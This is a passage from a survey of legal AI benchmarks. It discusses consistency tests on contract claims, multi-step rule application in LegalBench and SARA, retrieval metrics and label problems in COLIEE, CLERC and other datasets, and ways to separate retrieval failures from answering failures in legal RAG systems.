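COLIEE's statute task gives models less to memorise. The statements differ from year to year, the two answers are about equally common, and competitors may only use models released before a cutoff date. Fine-tuning works well on ContractNLI's fixed claims, but it did not help Alshehri and colleagues on this task. Their best fine-tuned model scored 77.3% on the older questions, below the best prompted model. Surface cues alone cannot easily explain a score of 96% under these conditions.

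The models' written reasoning was less reassuring. Alshehri and colleagues examined 813 wrong answers from five models. Qwen3-235B failed to mention a negation in the article in 56% of its wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 brought in articles it had not been given in 19% of its wrong answers. The team searched for these faults by keyword, so the 56% may include answers that took account of a negation without naming it. Kano's slides on the statute task, *COLIEE2024 task4summary*, list "What are the LLMs doing?" as an open question, which it still seems to be.

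If a model infers its answer from the contract, irrelevant changes to the request should not change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking ten models about the same contract and claim in four ways, three times each. When the request also showed the other 16 claims, Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of 90 answers, 8 for the better and 7 for the worse. Its accuracy barely changed, so these differences would not have been visible in an ordinary benchmark score. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 answers when asked to give the relevant label last instead of first, and 12 of these changes were for the worse.

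Ordinary randomness explains only some of this. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 answered consistently on 29 of 30 claims when given twelve identical requests, but on only 23 when the form of the request varied. Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong answer all twelve times for 6 of 30 claims. The gold answer may be debatable for some of those 6, but a lawyer would have to read the contracts to find out.

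*HARDEN* (2026) describes a way to search for harder versions of test cases that keep the same correct answer, and applies it to ContractNLI's labels. Edits that change the correct answer would be just as informative. For example, adding clause 14 to the agreement above changes one sentence and reverses the answer about advisers, so a model that relies on the usual answer, or on the first relevant clause, would get one of the two versions wrong.

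## Multi-step application of rules to facts

Multi-hop reasoning takes several steps, with later ones using the results of earlier ones. A multi-hop legal item usually combines a rule with a fact pattern, a short account of who did what. The model has to work out intermediate findings and combine them into a conclusion.

LegalBench's tasks on diversity jurisdiction, the power of US federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states, require a model to apply a rule with two conditions. No plaintiff may be from the same state as any defendant, and the amount at stake must be more than $75,000. In one of the easiest items, James from South Dakota sues Sophia from Virginia for $9,010,000. The intermediate findings are that the parties are from different states and that the amount is large enough, so the correct answer is "yes". A model that looked only at the amount would get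 the same mark on this item as one that checked both conditions.

### Supplied and remembered rules

LegalBench's rule-conclusion tasks supply the rule in the prompt. To test how much this helps, Guha and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two versions of several of these tasks, one that only named the rule and one that spelled out its conditions. Spelling out the conditions clearly raised the score on four tasks, including the one about Alice's bike and two on diversity jurisdiction. On the others, it made little difference or lowered the score. Guha and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have already learned some of the rules, and that some fact patterns were too hard for it even when the prompt included the rule.

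A prompt can also supply only part of a rule. The templates for the two hardest diversity tasks, printed in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), state both conditions but not which claims a court may add together to reach $75,000, and many items depend on this. A model can therefore fail a test of rule application because it doesn't know the missing part of the rule, unless solved examples in the prompt help it work that part out.

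### Diversity jurisdiction, from one claim to eight

A plaintiff may add up several claims against the same defendant but not claims against different defendants, and two plaintiffs may not add their claims together. The six tasks introduce these complications gradually.

| Task | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Claims by each plaintiff against each defendant | What the model has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
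| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Two states and one amount |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Claims against different defendants, which stay separate |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Two claims that can be added |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Claims by different plaintiffs, which stay separate |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Claims that can be added for each plaintiff, but not across plaintiffs |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | All of these, with eight claims |

A program generated the items by varying the names, claims and amounts at random. Guha and colleagues expect first-year law students to get all of them right.

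Here is an invented item for the sixth task:

> Priya is from Ohio. Tom is from Ohio. Grace is from Nevada. Hector is from Maine. Priya and Tom both sue Grace for negligence for $41,000 and trespass for $32,000. Priya and Tom both sue Hector for defamation for $28,000 and breach of contract for $46,000.

One way to solve it takes six steps:

1. Sort the parties. Priya and Tom are the plaintiffs, and Grace and Hector are the defendants.
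2. Compare the states of the two sides. Ohio is neither Nevada nor Maine, so the first condition holds. Priya and Tom may share a state because they are on the same side.
3. Decide which claims to add. Each plaintiff may add their own two claims against the same defendant.
4. Add them. Each plaintiff claims $73,000 from Grace and $74,000 from Hector.
5. Compare the totals with the threshold. Neither is more than $75,000.
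6. Conclude that there is no diversity jurisdiction.

A mistake in the third step could reverse the answer. Adding both plaintiffs' claims against Grace gives $146,000, and adding Priya's claims against both defendants gives $147,000.

The two sample items that Guha and colleagues print for this task are faulty. Each gives two home states for one defendant (in one item, the same state twice) and none for the other. In the item with the gold answer "yes", Emma and Noah sue Elijah and Liam, but the facts never mention where Liam is from. A careful model would answer that the facts are insufficient. If the test items have the same fault, some of the models' errors on this task may be caused by the benchmark.

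### Right answers from broken chains

If a model gets each of the six steps right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it gets all six right in about 74% of items (0.95⁶).

The model reasons correctly on 74% of items, but its score could be higher because a broken chain of reasoning can still end in the right answer. If half of the broken chains do, the model scores 74% + 13% = 87%. A model that reasoned correctly on 87% of items and never reached a right answer through faulty reasoning would get the same score, although a lawyer could rely on its reasoning more often.

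The invented item has this weakness. A model would correctly answer "no" even if it wrongly treated two plaintiffs from Ohio as ruling out diversity, or if it compared each claim with $75,000 without adding any together. Benchmark builders can catch such errors by pairing the item with a near copy that has a different answer. If the trespass claim were $35,000 and the contract claim $48,000, every total would be $76,000 and the answer would be "yes", so a model making either error would get it wrong.

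Guha and colleagues found a case in which GPT-3.5 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the example, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly concluded that there was no diversity jurisdiction and that the amount was too small. But it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, when under the rule that makes them diverse.

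### Grading the conclusion and the explanation

For the 12 tasks that rule-conclusion and rule-application share, a legally trained grader graded the models' explanations using an answer guide. An explanation counted as correct if it had no errors of logic or arithmetic and didn't misstate the rule, the facts or the outcome. It counted as containing analysis if it drew the necessary inferences from the facts.

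For the sale of Alice's bike, the grading works like this:

| Explanation | Correct? | Contains analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| The common law governs the sale because it governs all goods | No | No |
| The Uniform Commercial Code governs the sale, with no mention that a bike is a good | Yes | No |
| The Uniform Commercial Code governs the sale because a bike is a good | Yes | Yes |

In 2023, the three commercial models scored as follows:

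| Model | Conclusion | Correctness | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

GPT-3.5's correctness score for explanations is almost 20 points below its score for conclusions, which suggests that many of its right conclusions came with a faulty explanation. The comparison is only approximate because the explanations came from a separate prompt and the grader read just 30 for each diversity task. The gap between correctness and analysis is easier to interpret because an incorrect explanation automatically fails on analysis. About 14% of GPT-3.5's explanations contained no errors but lacked adequate reasoning, compared with 2.5% of GPT-4's.

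Researchers can sometimes find the step a model gets wrong without reading its explanations, by grouping items according to the step that decides them. To identify hearsay, a lawyer asks whether there was a statement, whether someone made it outside court, and whether a party is using it to prove that what it asserts is true. GPT-4 was right on 97% of ordinary hearsay items, 75% of items where the statement was a gesture, such as pointing, and only 45% of items where the party was using the statement for another purpose. For example, a party might quote Alex's claim that Real Madrid is the world's greatest team only to show that Alex follows soccer. Each group has between 12 and 29 items, so the differences are rough, but they suggest that purpose is the hardest step.

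Hu and colleagues consider LegalBench's measures inadequate for evaluating complex, multi-step reasoning. The criticism applies more to the conclusion scores than to the explanations, because a person checked the explanations for reasoning errors.

Later models do better overall on LegalBench, the benchmark by Guha and colleagues. The testing company Vals AI publicly ranks models on it. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.6%, while GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had 80.5%. These totals are a weak measure of how well models apply rules, because rule-conclusion accounts for only 12 of the 162 tasks and, by the count of Chen and colleagues, 2.5% of the items.

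### Tax law in SARA

SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment) tests longer chains of reasoning. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). The benchmark consists of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 handwritten cases about taxpayers. In 276 cases, the model decides whether a claim follows from the law and the facts, for instance that a taxpayer's exemption for 2015 is $4,000. In the other 100, it calculates how much tax a taxpayer owes.

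Sections of the tax code often depend on terms defined elsewhere in the code. They also contain placeholders, such as "the taxpayer", that the reader has to fill with the right person or amount from the facts. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) contrasts tax reasoning with ordinary maths tests, which use a small set of rules that models learn in training. In SARA, the model has to take the rules from the text it is given.

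SARA's statutes are clearer than real tax law because its creators edited them to be self-contained and unambiguous. They also translated the statutes and cases into Prolog, a programming language in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules. According to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), the Prolog version solves every case, so each case has a definite answer. SARA does not test whether a model can decide what an unclear provision means, which lawyers often have to do before they can apply it.

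Early models did poorly on the yes/no cases. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) recounts that BERT barely beat always choosing the most common answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports 91% for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Most models in that comparison still did poorly on the tax amounts, although DeepSeek-R1 did not.

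Some of the improvement may come from memorization. SARA has been public since 2020, and *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) points out that OpenAI used a SARA case word for word when it presented GPT-4 in March 2023.

Scores for tax amounts also depend on how much error a benchmark allows. LegalBench accepts any answer within 10% of the correct amount. Suppose someone owes $20,000, and the model overlooks a $2,000 deduction from income taxed at 28%. Its answer of $20,560 would be less than 3% too high, so LegalBench would mark it correct even though the model missed a rule.

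In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) count a tax amount as correct only if it is within $1 of the right answer. They tested eight models on 35 tax-amount cases chosen to be hard. The models either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program that a computer then ran. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44.4%, when it wrote Prolog without solved examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 41.2% by answering directly. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for o3 runs from about 29% to 60%, so the order of the leading models could easily be due to chance. These results are not comparable with the 91% above because the cases and the type of answer differ.

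Solved examples raised o3's accuracy in calculating airline baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%, but lowered its accuracy in calculating tax amounts from 44.4% to 15.2%. Results on one set of rules may therefore be a poor predictor of results on another, even with the same model and method.

Because a Prolog program sets out the rules and facts it uses, Dou and colleagues could compare each faulty program with a correct one and see where it went wrong. They did this for cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed at every attempt. When the models had no solved examples, the errors were as follows:

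| Type of error | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Housing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | 35% | 12% | 93.5% |
| Right rule, wrong facts | 52% | 6% | none |
| Arithmetic or thresholds | 13% | 75% | none |
| Programming mistake | none | 7% | 6.5% |

In the tax cases, most errors happened before the model did any arithmetic, and a calculator would fix few of these. For example, the model might have chosen the wrong filing status or misjudged who was a dependant.

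### Deadlines and crime amounts

Lawyers routinely calculate deadlines and sums of money, but Hou and colleagues found that few benchmarks test this. The legal difficulty is in deciding which days or amounts to count, since the arithmetic is usually easy.

A good set of deadline items would include many different starting days, because a model can count wrongly and still reach the right date. For example, an invented rule might allow 30 days for an appeal, starting on the day after a party receives the judgment, and move a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day. If a party receives a judgment on Friday 2 January 2026, the thirtieth day is Sunday 1 February, so the deadline is Monday 2 February. A model that wrongly counted 2 January as the first day would end on Saturday 31 January, and the weekend rule would take it to the same Monday. The model would get full marks for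 this item, but its answer would be a day early for a judgment received on a Wednesday.

Crime amounts present a similar problem. Suppose a thief takes a phone worth 3,000 yuan and a bicycle worth 800 yuan, then sells the phone for 1,500 yuan. If the law counts the value of the stolen goods, the amount is 3,800 yuan. A model that adds every number in the story gets 5,300 yuan because it wrongly includes the resale price, even though its arithmetic is correct.

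### Chains through several provisions

*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning across several provisions of Korean law. In one question, Person B forges an official certificate, and Person A buys it and uses it to apply for a job. The model has to say what penalties they face. Article 225 of the Criminal Act sets a maximum of ten years in prison for the forgery. Article 229 covers using the document but only refers to the penalty for forging it, so the model has to go back to Article 225 to find that Person A also faces up to ten years.

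GPT-4o drafted the KoBLEX questions by starting from a single provision and adding others. Lee and colleagues then had it check whether only some of the provisions were enough to answer each question, and they discarded any question that didn't need all of them. This check is useful because a question that cites three provisions may need only one. Law graduates and students revised the remaining questions. Of the final 226 questions, 125 need two provisions, 46 need three and 55 need only one, so the overall score only partly measures multi-hop reasoning.

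Lee and colleagues give separate scores for the provisions a system finds and for its written answer. Their best system, which used GPT-4o, found exactly the right provisions for 27% of the questions, while an LLM judge gave its answers an average of 67 out of 100. Many answers must have earned credit even though the system had missed a provision or added an irrelevant one. GPT-4o averaged 55 when it answered from memory, but only 36 when it was given the results of a simple search, which were mostly the wrong provisions.

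### Scoring the steps

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) describes another recent benchmark, MSLR, which builds IRAC items from real Chinese judgments. The paper also reports that scores on several legal benchmarks fall sharply when tasks need multi-step reasoning. Tasks with more steps are often harder in other ways too, so lower scores alone don't prove that the extra steps cause the drop.

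Scoring each step gives more direct evidence. For *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (Kang, Qu and colleagues, 2023), law students wrote out every step of the reasoning for 50 scenarios. Thirty were about whether someone counts as a dependent child under Australian social security law, and 20 were about Malaysian contract law. The reasoning averaged 4.8 steps for the Australian scenarios and 9.3 for the Malaysian ones.

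The students then graded ChatGPT's reasoning on 40 scenarios. They judged it well reasoned in only two, and it never gave a complete and correct chain of reasoning, although some of its final answers were right. When Kang and colleagues gave ChatGPT all of the students' steps except the conclusion, its average F1 on the final answers rose from 0.49 to more than 0.86. This suggests that building the chain was harder for it than drawing the conclusion. The size of the rise is less informative, since the last step before a conclusion often reveals the answer. The experiment also used an early version of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence for the method than for what current models can do.

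Grading steps is difficult because lawyers can reach the same conclusion by different routes. They also make assumptions when facts are missing, such as that a 20-year-old is unmarried. The students' agreement beyond chance was 0.75 out of 1 without the questions about assumptions and 0.55 with them. A benchmark that accepts only one list of steps would penalise a model for a reasonable assumption that isn't on the list.

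Another approach is to score a later decision only when the one before it was right. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgments, does this alongside ordinary scoring. Suppose a model predicts the right type of outcome in 80 of 100 cases and the exact sentence in 48. Its sentencing accuracy is 48% overall, but 60% among the 80 cases where it got the type of outcome right. The 60% better measures how well the model sets sentences, while the 48% is closer to what a user would experience. *JusticeAxis* also includes faulty judgments, each labelled with the step where it goes wrong.

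## Retrieval of cases, statutes and passages

In a retrieval task, a system has to find the text it needs in a collection of cases, statutes or contracts, whereas most of the tasks so far provide that text. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks out documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. If the search misses the case that settles the question, even an excellent model may give a wrong answer.

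Most of the systems below search with BM25, an embedding model, or both. BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system then ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's.

### Queries, collections, units and labels

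A query can be a question, a set of facts or a whole case. COLIEE's case-retrieval task uses a whole Canadian court decision with its citations removed, and the system has to find the earlier cases that the decision cited. These decisions typically run from 4,000 to 60,000 words, and few lawyers would use one as a search query. CLERC, a benchmark of US federal cases, uses a block of text from a decision instead. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* introduced two sets with more natural queries. Bar Exam QA uses short stories that each end in a legal question, and Housing Statute QA uses one-sentence questions about a state's housing law.

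A larger collection contains more irrelevant documents that a system could return by mistake, though each search may cover only part of the collection. Housing Statute QA has 1.8 million statutes, but the search for each question covers only those of the relevant state or territory, which number between 10,676 and 155,974.

Depending on the benchmark, a system may have to retrieve a case, an article of a code, a paragraph or an exact passage. LegalBench-RAG tests retrieval of exact passages from contracts and similar documents, and a benchmark of this kind can therefore penalise a system for returning too much text.

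Finally, a retrieval benchmark needs labels showing which documents are relevant. These can come from citations, experts or the answer key to an exam.

| Benchmark | Queries | Collection | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLIEE 2023, cases | 319 Canadian decisions | 1,335 decisions | Citations |
| COLIEE 2023, statutes | 101 bar exam statements | 768 articles | Legal experts |
| CLERC | 105,000 blocks of text | 1.8 million decisions | Citations |
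| LegalBench-RAG | 6,858 questions about documents | 714 documents | Automatic labelling |
| Bar Exam QA | 3,010 exam questions | 856,835 passages | Answer keys and a law student |
| Housing Statute QA | 6,853 yes/no questions | 1,837,403 statutes | Legal researchers |

### Scoring one list of ten results

Suppose a collection contains four cases relevant to a query. A system returns ten results, which include three of these cases at ranks 1, 3 and 8.

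Recall at k is the share of the relevant documents that appear in the first k results. If a query has four relevant documents, with three in the first 10 results and two in the first 5, recall at 10 is 3/4, or 0.75, and recall at 5 is 2/4, or 0.5.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also depends on the order of the results, and Hu and colleagues list it among the standard measures for case retrieval. A relevant result in place r scores 1 / log₂(r + 1) points, so the first place is worth 1 point, the third 0.5 and the eighth about 0.32, which gives the list a total of 1.82. A perfect list, with the four relevant cases in the first four places, would score 2.56, so nDCG at 10 is 1.82 / 2.56, or 0.71. If experts have graded the documents by relevance, the points for each place are multiplied by the document's grade.

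F2 combines precision (P) and recall (R) like F1 but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

With a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.75, F2 is 0.58. The table compares the original list with two variations.

| What the system returns | Recall at 10 | nDCG at 10 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, relevant ones in places 1, 3 and 8 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| The same ten, relevant ones in places 8, 9 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
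| Only the first three results of the original list | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Only nDCG reflects the time a lawyer would waste on the second list. F1 is higher for the short list, while F2 is higher for the long ones because they contain one more relevant case. F2 suits a search whose results go to a language model, since the model can ignore irrelevant articles but can't use any that the search missed.

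### Averaging in COLIEE's statute task

In COLIEE's statute-retrieval task, the system receives a statement from the Japanese bar exam and has to return the articles of the Civil Code that show whether it is true. If either of two articles would be enough, both count as relevant. Hou and colleagues list the best result on the 2023 edition as a precision of 72.77, a recall of 87.12 and an F2 of 80.85. These figures seem inconsistent, because the formula gives a higher F2:

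5 × 0.7277 × 0.8712 / (4 × 0.7277 + 0.8712) ≈ 0.838

The explanation is in the averaging. Under the rules of COLIEE (2023), scorers calculate precision, recall and F2 for each question and then average each of them over all questions. The average of the F2 scores is usually lower than the F2 of the averages, as in this example with two questions:

| | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
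| Question B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Applying the formula to the averages in the last row would give 0.75. The average F2 cannot exceed that figure, so a higher reported F2 would indicate an error.

The reported F2 is almost certainly an average over questions, because the reported recall of 87.12% would be impossible if the scorers had pooled the articles. According to *Summary of the Competition on Legal Information Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023* (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, 2023), 72 of the 101 questions have one relevant article and 29 have two, which makes 130 articles. Finding 113 of them would give a pooled recall of 86.9%, and finding 114 would give 87.7%. With an average over questions, 88/101 gives 87.128...%, which matches the reported figure if the later digits are dropped. The official winner's reported F2 is also lower than the formula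 gives, at 75.7 instead of 77.8.

*Enhancing Legal Document Retrieval* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the 80.85 from a system run after the competition, so it is not an official result. BM25 first narrows the 768 articles to 500, a BERT model filters these, and GPT-4 rates the remaining candidates from 0 to 100. Without GPT-4, the system had a recall of 92% but a precision of only 27%, so GPT-4 mainly helped by removing irrelevant articles.

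GPT-4 may also have seen the exam questions in training. Slides from COLIEE (2024) mention concerns about contamination and reproducibility after the use of GPT-4 in 2023. The organisers responded by requiring any outside model to be available to other teams and to have public training data.

### Why citations make incomplete labels

Judges cite enough cases to support a decision, but rarely all the cases that would support it. COLIEE counts a retrieved case as correct only if the query case refers to it. If twelve earlier cases state the same rule and the judge cites two of them, a system that returns only the other ten scores zero, even though a lawyer could have relied on any of those ten.

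Citations can also make an unhelpful case count as correct. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer that contained a decomposed snail. Courts around the world still cite it for points of law unrelated to snails or ginger beer. A system given only the facts of the new case has little chance of finding it.

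Expert labels can be incomplete too. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 532 questions and 588 Canadian decisions. A language model wrote the questions from real cases, and law students and a paralegal wrote the gold answers and identified supporting cases. For 30 questions, experts then judged the cases that four of the best systems had returned, and the team added the relevant ones to the gold answers.

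The systems' nDCG scores rose substantially, which means that the original labels had marked many relevant cases as wrong. Recall fell for most systems because it is divided by the number of gold cases, which had grown. Suppose a question had two gold cases and a system found one of them, for a recall of 1/2. If the experts add four more gold cases and the system had found one of those, its recall falls to 2/6, even though the experts judged more of its results relevant.

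The ranking of the systems barely changed, with one pair swapping places on each measure. Incomplete labels may therefore distort scores more than comparisons between systems. But the evidence covers only 30 questions and four systems, and the experts judged only what those four returned, so a fifth system that found different relevant cases would still lose points for them.

### Finding cases in COLIEE, CLERC and LeCaRD

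Scores in COLIEE's case-retrieval task are low but have improved. The best F1 was 0.30 in 2023, 0.34 in 2025 and 0.42 in 2026. Each year has a new test set, so some of the change may reflect easier queries. Unlike the statute task, the case-retrieval task pools the results of all queries, so decisions that cite many cases count for more.

Ngo and colleagues won in 2026 with 42% precision and 42% recall. Their first search used an embedding model, which put about 44% of the cited cases in its top 10 and 83 to 85% in its top 200. The later stages only reordered and shortened this list, so they could not recover the remaining cases, roughly 15%. To decide how many results to return, they used another model to predict how many cases each decision had cited. This helps on the benchmark, but a lawyer wants the useful cases, regardless of how many the judge cited.

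The team also removed every candidate that was one of the queries, because decisions in the dataset rarely cite query cases. This shortcut depends on how the organisers built the dataset and would be useless in a law firm. Another filter removed cases decided after the query case, which also makes sense outside the dataset.

CLERC's collection is far larger than COLIEE's. In tests for *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, BM25 had a recall at 10 of 11.8% on CLERC and 38.1% on COLIEE. The embedding model E5-large-v2 scored lower on both, with 6.8% and 32.7%. The CLERC test required the system to match a block of text to a whole case, although a judge often cites a case for a single passage. The team expects searching for the relevant passage to give higher scores.

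For LeCaRD, a dataset of Chinese cases, the best result that Hou and colleagues list is a precision of 66.8%. Precision alone is hard to interpret, because a system can raise it by returning only the one or two cases it ranks highest. The meaning of "similar" in such a dataset is also open to question, since a system might match criminal cases by the charge alone, without comparing what happened. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) audits the role of the charge in several of these benchmarks.

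### Questions that don't share words with the law

Lawyers often have to find a rule that uses none of their client's words. Citation-based benchmarks rarely test this, because a judge who cites a case often restates its rule in similar words. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* measures the overlap in wording between queries and gold passages on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap is 0.27 for COLIEE and 0.26 for CLERC, but 0.09 for Housing Statute QA and 0.07 for Bar Exam QA.

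In one bar exam question, a newspaper reports true rumours about a woman's birth, and she sues for invasion of privacy. The passage that a system should retrieve lists defences to a claim for public disclosure of private facts and explains that truth is not one of them. The question never names this type of claim, so a keyword search has few words to match.

On Bar Exam QA, BM25's recall at 10 was only 5.0%, and E5-large-v2's was 7.0%. BM25 found 7.7% of the gold passages taken from a commercial answer key, but only 0.75% of those that a law student had picked by hand. The explanations in an answer key probably repeat words from the questions.

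The paper gives the recall at 10 of a larger model, E5-mistral, as 15.3% for the whole set, but 3.3% and 11.9% for the two parts. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because recall for the whole set is an average over the two parts and can't be higher than both.

On Housing Statute QA, BM25's recall at 10 was 40.8% if finding one of the gold statutes was enough, but 18.3% if it had to find them all. The stricter measure may be too harsh because some of the yes/no questions were made by splitting up multiple-choice ones, and a statute relevant to the original question may not be relevant to each part.

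The team then asked GPT-3.5 to name the legal issue and state the rule, and added its reply to the query. BM25's recall rose from 5.0% to 11.3% on the bar exam questions and from 40.8% to 51.1% on the housing questions. Having GPT-3.5 rephrase the bar exam questions didn't help, so the gain came from the legal terms it supplied. In Pauline's case, GPT-3.5 correctly named public disclosure of private facts but wrongly suggested that truth might be a defence. The reply could still help the search because it contained the right words.

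### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare embedding models. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) combines ten datasets of cases, legislation, regulatory guidance, contracts and legal literature from six jurisdictions, including Australia, Ireland and Singapore. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026), a report on a small legal embedding model, lists nDCG at 10 scores on MLEB of 79.6 for Voyage-law-2, a model specialised in law, and 70.8 for OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding-3-large.

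The choice of benchmark can change the ranking. In the same report, the OpenAI model scores slightly higher than the small open model Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B on MLEB (70.8 to 69.9) but lower on the legal part of MTEB, an older benchmark (59.4 to 62.2). Butler and Butler criticise two of the MTEB datasets because their labels come from cases and statutes that lawyers cited in the Indian Supreme Court.

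Butler and Butler also object to LegalBench-RAG, which they consider mostly simple yes/no questions. One question names a contract and both companies, then asks whether the contract includes a right of first refusal. These details make the contract easy to find, so the hard part is finding the passage. This is a fair test for a lawyer who already has the contract, but it barely tests the ability to search a large archive.

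CanLegalRAGBench uses questions written in the style of real users. When asked how to stop an ex-partner who keeps entering the user's house, two systems returned a case about police entering a suspect's home. BM25 had an nDCG at 10 of 0.16, while the best system, which used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, reached 0.52. That system drafts an answer and uses the draft to search again, much like adding GPT-3.5's reply to a query.

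*UK-PRBENCH* (2026) tests how well embedding models retrieve single paragraphs from UK precedents, before and after fine-tuning on the task. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, all ten large models scored lowest on retrieval among the legal categories, at 48 to 54%. The categories use different tasks, so retrieval isn't necessarily the hardest.

### Telling a retrieval failure from an answering failure

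Researchers can find out whether the search or the language model caused a wrong answer by asking the same question with no documents, with the documents the search returned, and with the gold documents.

| No documents | Retrieved documents | Gold documents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search failed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The search helped |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't use the right text, or the gold answer or document is faulty |
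| Right | Wrong | Right | The retrieved documents misled the model |
| Right | Right | Right | The model may not have needed the documents |

The fourth pattern is a risk in practice, since GPT-4o did worse on the Korean benchmark KoBLEX with the results of a simple search than when it answered from memory. A single run of each condition isn't enough for yes/no questions, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. Repeating the runs and checking whether the search returned a gold document makes the diagnosis more reliable.

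*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* includes all three conditions. These are the accuracies of two models from 2024, with the best search result for Llama:

| Model and questions | No documents | Retrieved | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, housing | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, bar exam | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, housing | 58.8% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, bar exam | 37.8% | 45.0% | 57.4% |

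On the housing questions, search raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 29.8 points when the model was given the gold statutes. A perfect search would therefore add only about six more points, and the model still got 22% of the questions wrong with the right statute. On the bar exam questions, search added half a point out of a possible 13. Better search would help more there, but the model still got 37% wrong with the gold passage. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 68.8% with the same gold passages, so at least some of the smaller model's errors occurred because it failed to use the text.

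*Legal RAG Bench* has 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and 4,876 passages from a guide to that law. Butler and Butler combined three embedding models with two language models and sorted the errors into three types. An answer that the retrieved passages don't support is a hallucination, even if it is correct. A supported but wrong answer is a retrieval error if the gold passage was not retrieved and a reasoning error if it was.

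| Embedding model | Gold passage retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 94% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76.5% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 74% |

Changing the embedding model shifted the share of correct answers by up to 20 points, while changing the language model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted it by less than two. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval limits how well many legal RAG systems can perform. Their company, Isaacus, makes Kanon 2 Embedder, which did best in their test. Zhao and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than its competitors on Canadian cases. The two tests used different texts and some different competitors, so both results could be right.

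The table also shows that a system can often answer correctly without the gold passage. With Text Embedding 3 Large, at least 24.5% of the answers were correct even though the search had missed the gold passage. Other passages probably contained the answer in many cases, since the grader found that the retrieved passages supported 91.5% of the answers given with this embedding model. Asking the same questions without documents would show how many the language models can answer from memory.

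## Question answering, from exams to legal research

Question-answering tests range from multiple-choice exam questions to research problems in which a model has three hours to search case law. The table orders the formats by how much of the answer the model has to supply.

| Format | What the model must supply | What it can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A choice between printed options | Naming the issue, stating the rule, citing anything |
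| Short recall | A rule or an article, from memory | Applying the rule to facts |
| Essay | The issues, the rules and the reasoning | Asking for missing facts |
| Advice to the public | An answer that a non-lawyer can act on | Usually, a full set of legal authorities |
| Research with search tools | The authorities as well as the answer | Strategy, negotiation and other work with no agreed answer |

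### Multiple-choice exams

Multiple-choice exams come with an answer key and often a pass mark that people already understand. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models passed legal exams, but argue that exam-style questions are not enough to determine which legal tasks a model can do reliably.

Guessing raises the scores. If each question has four options and one right answer, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score

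k + (1 − k) / 4.

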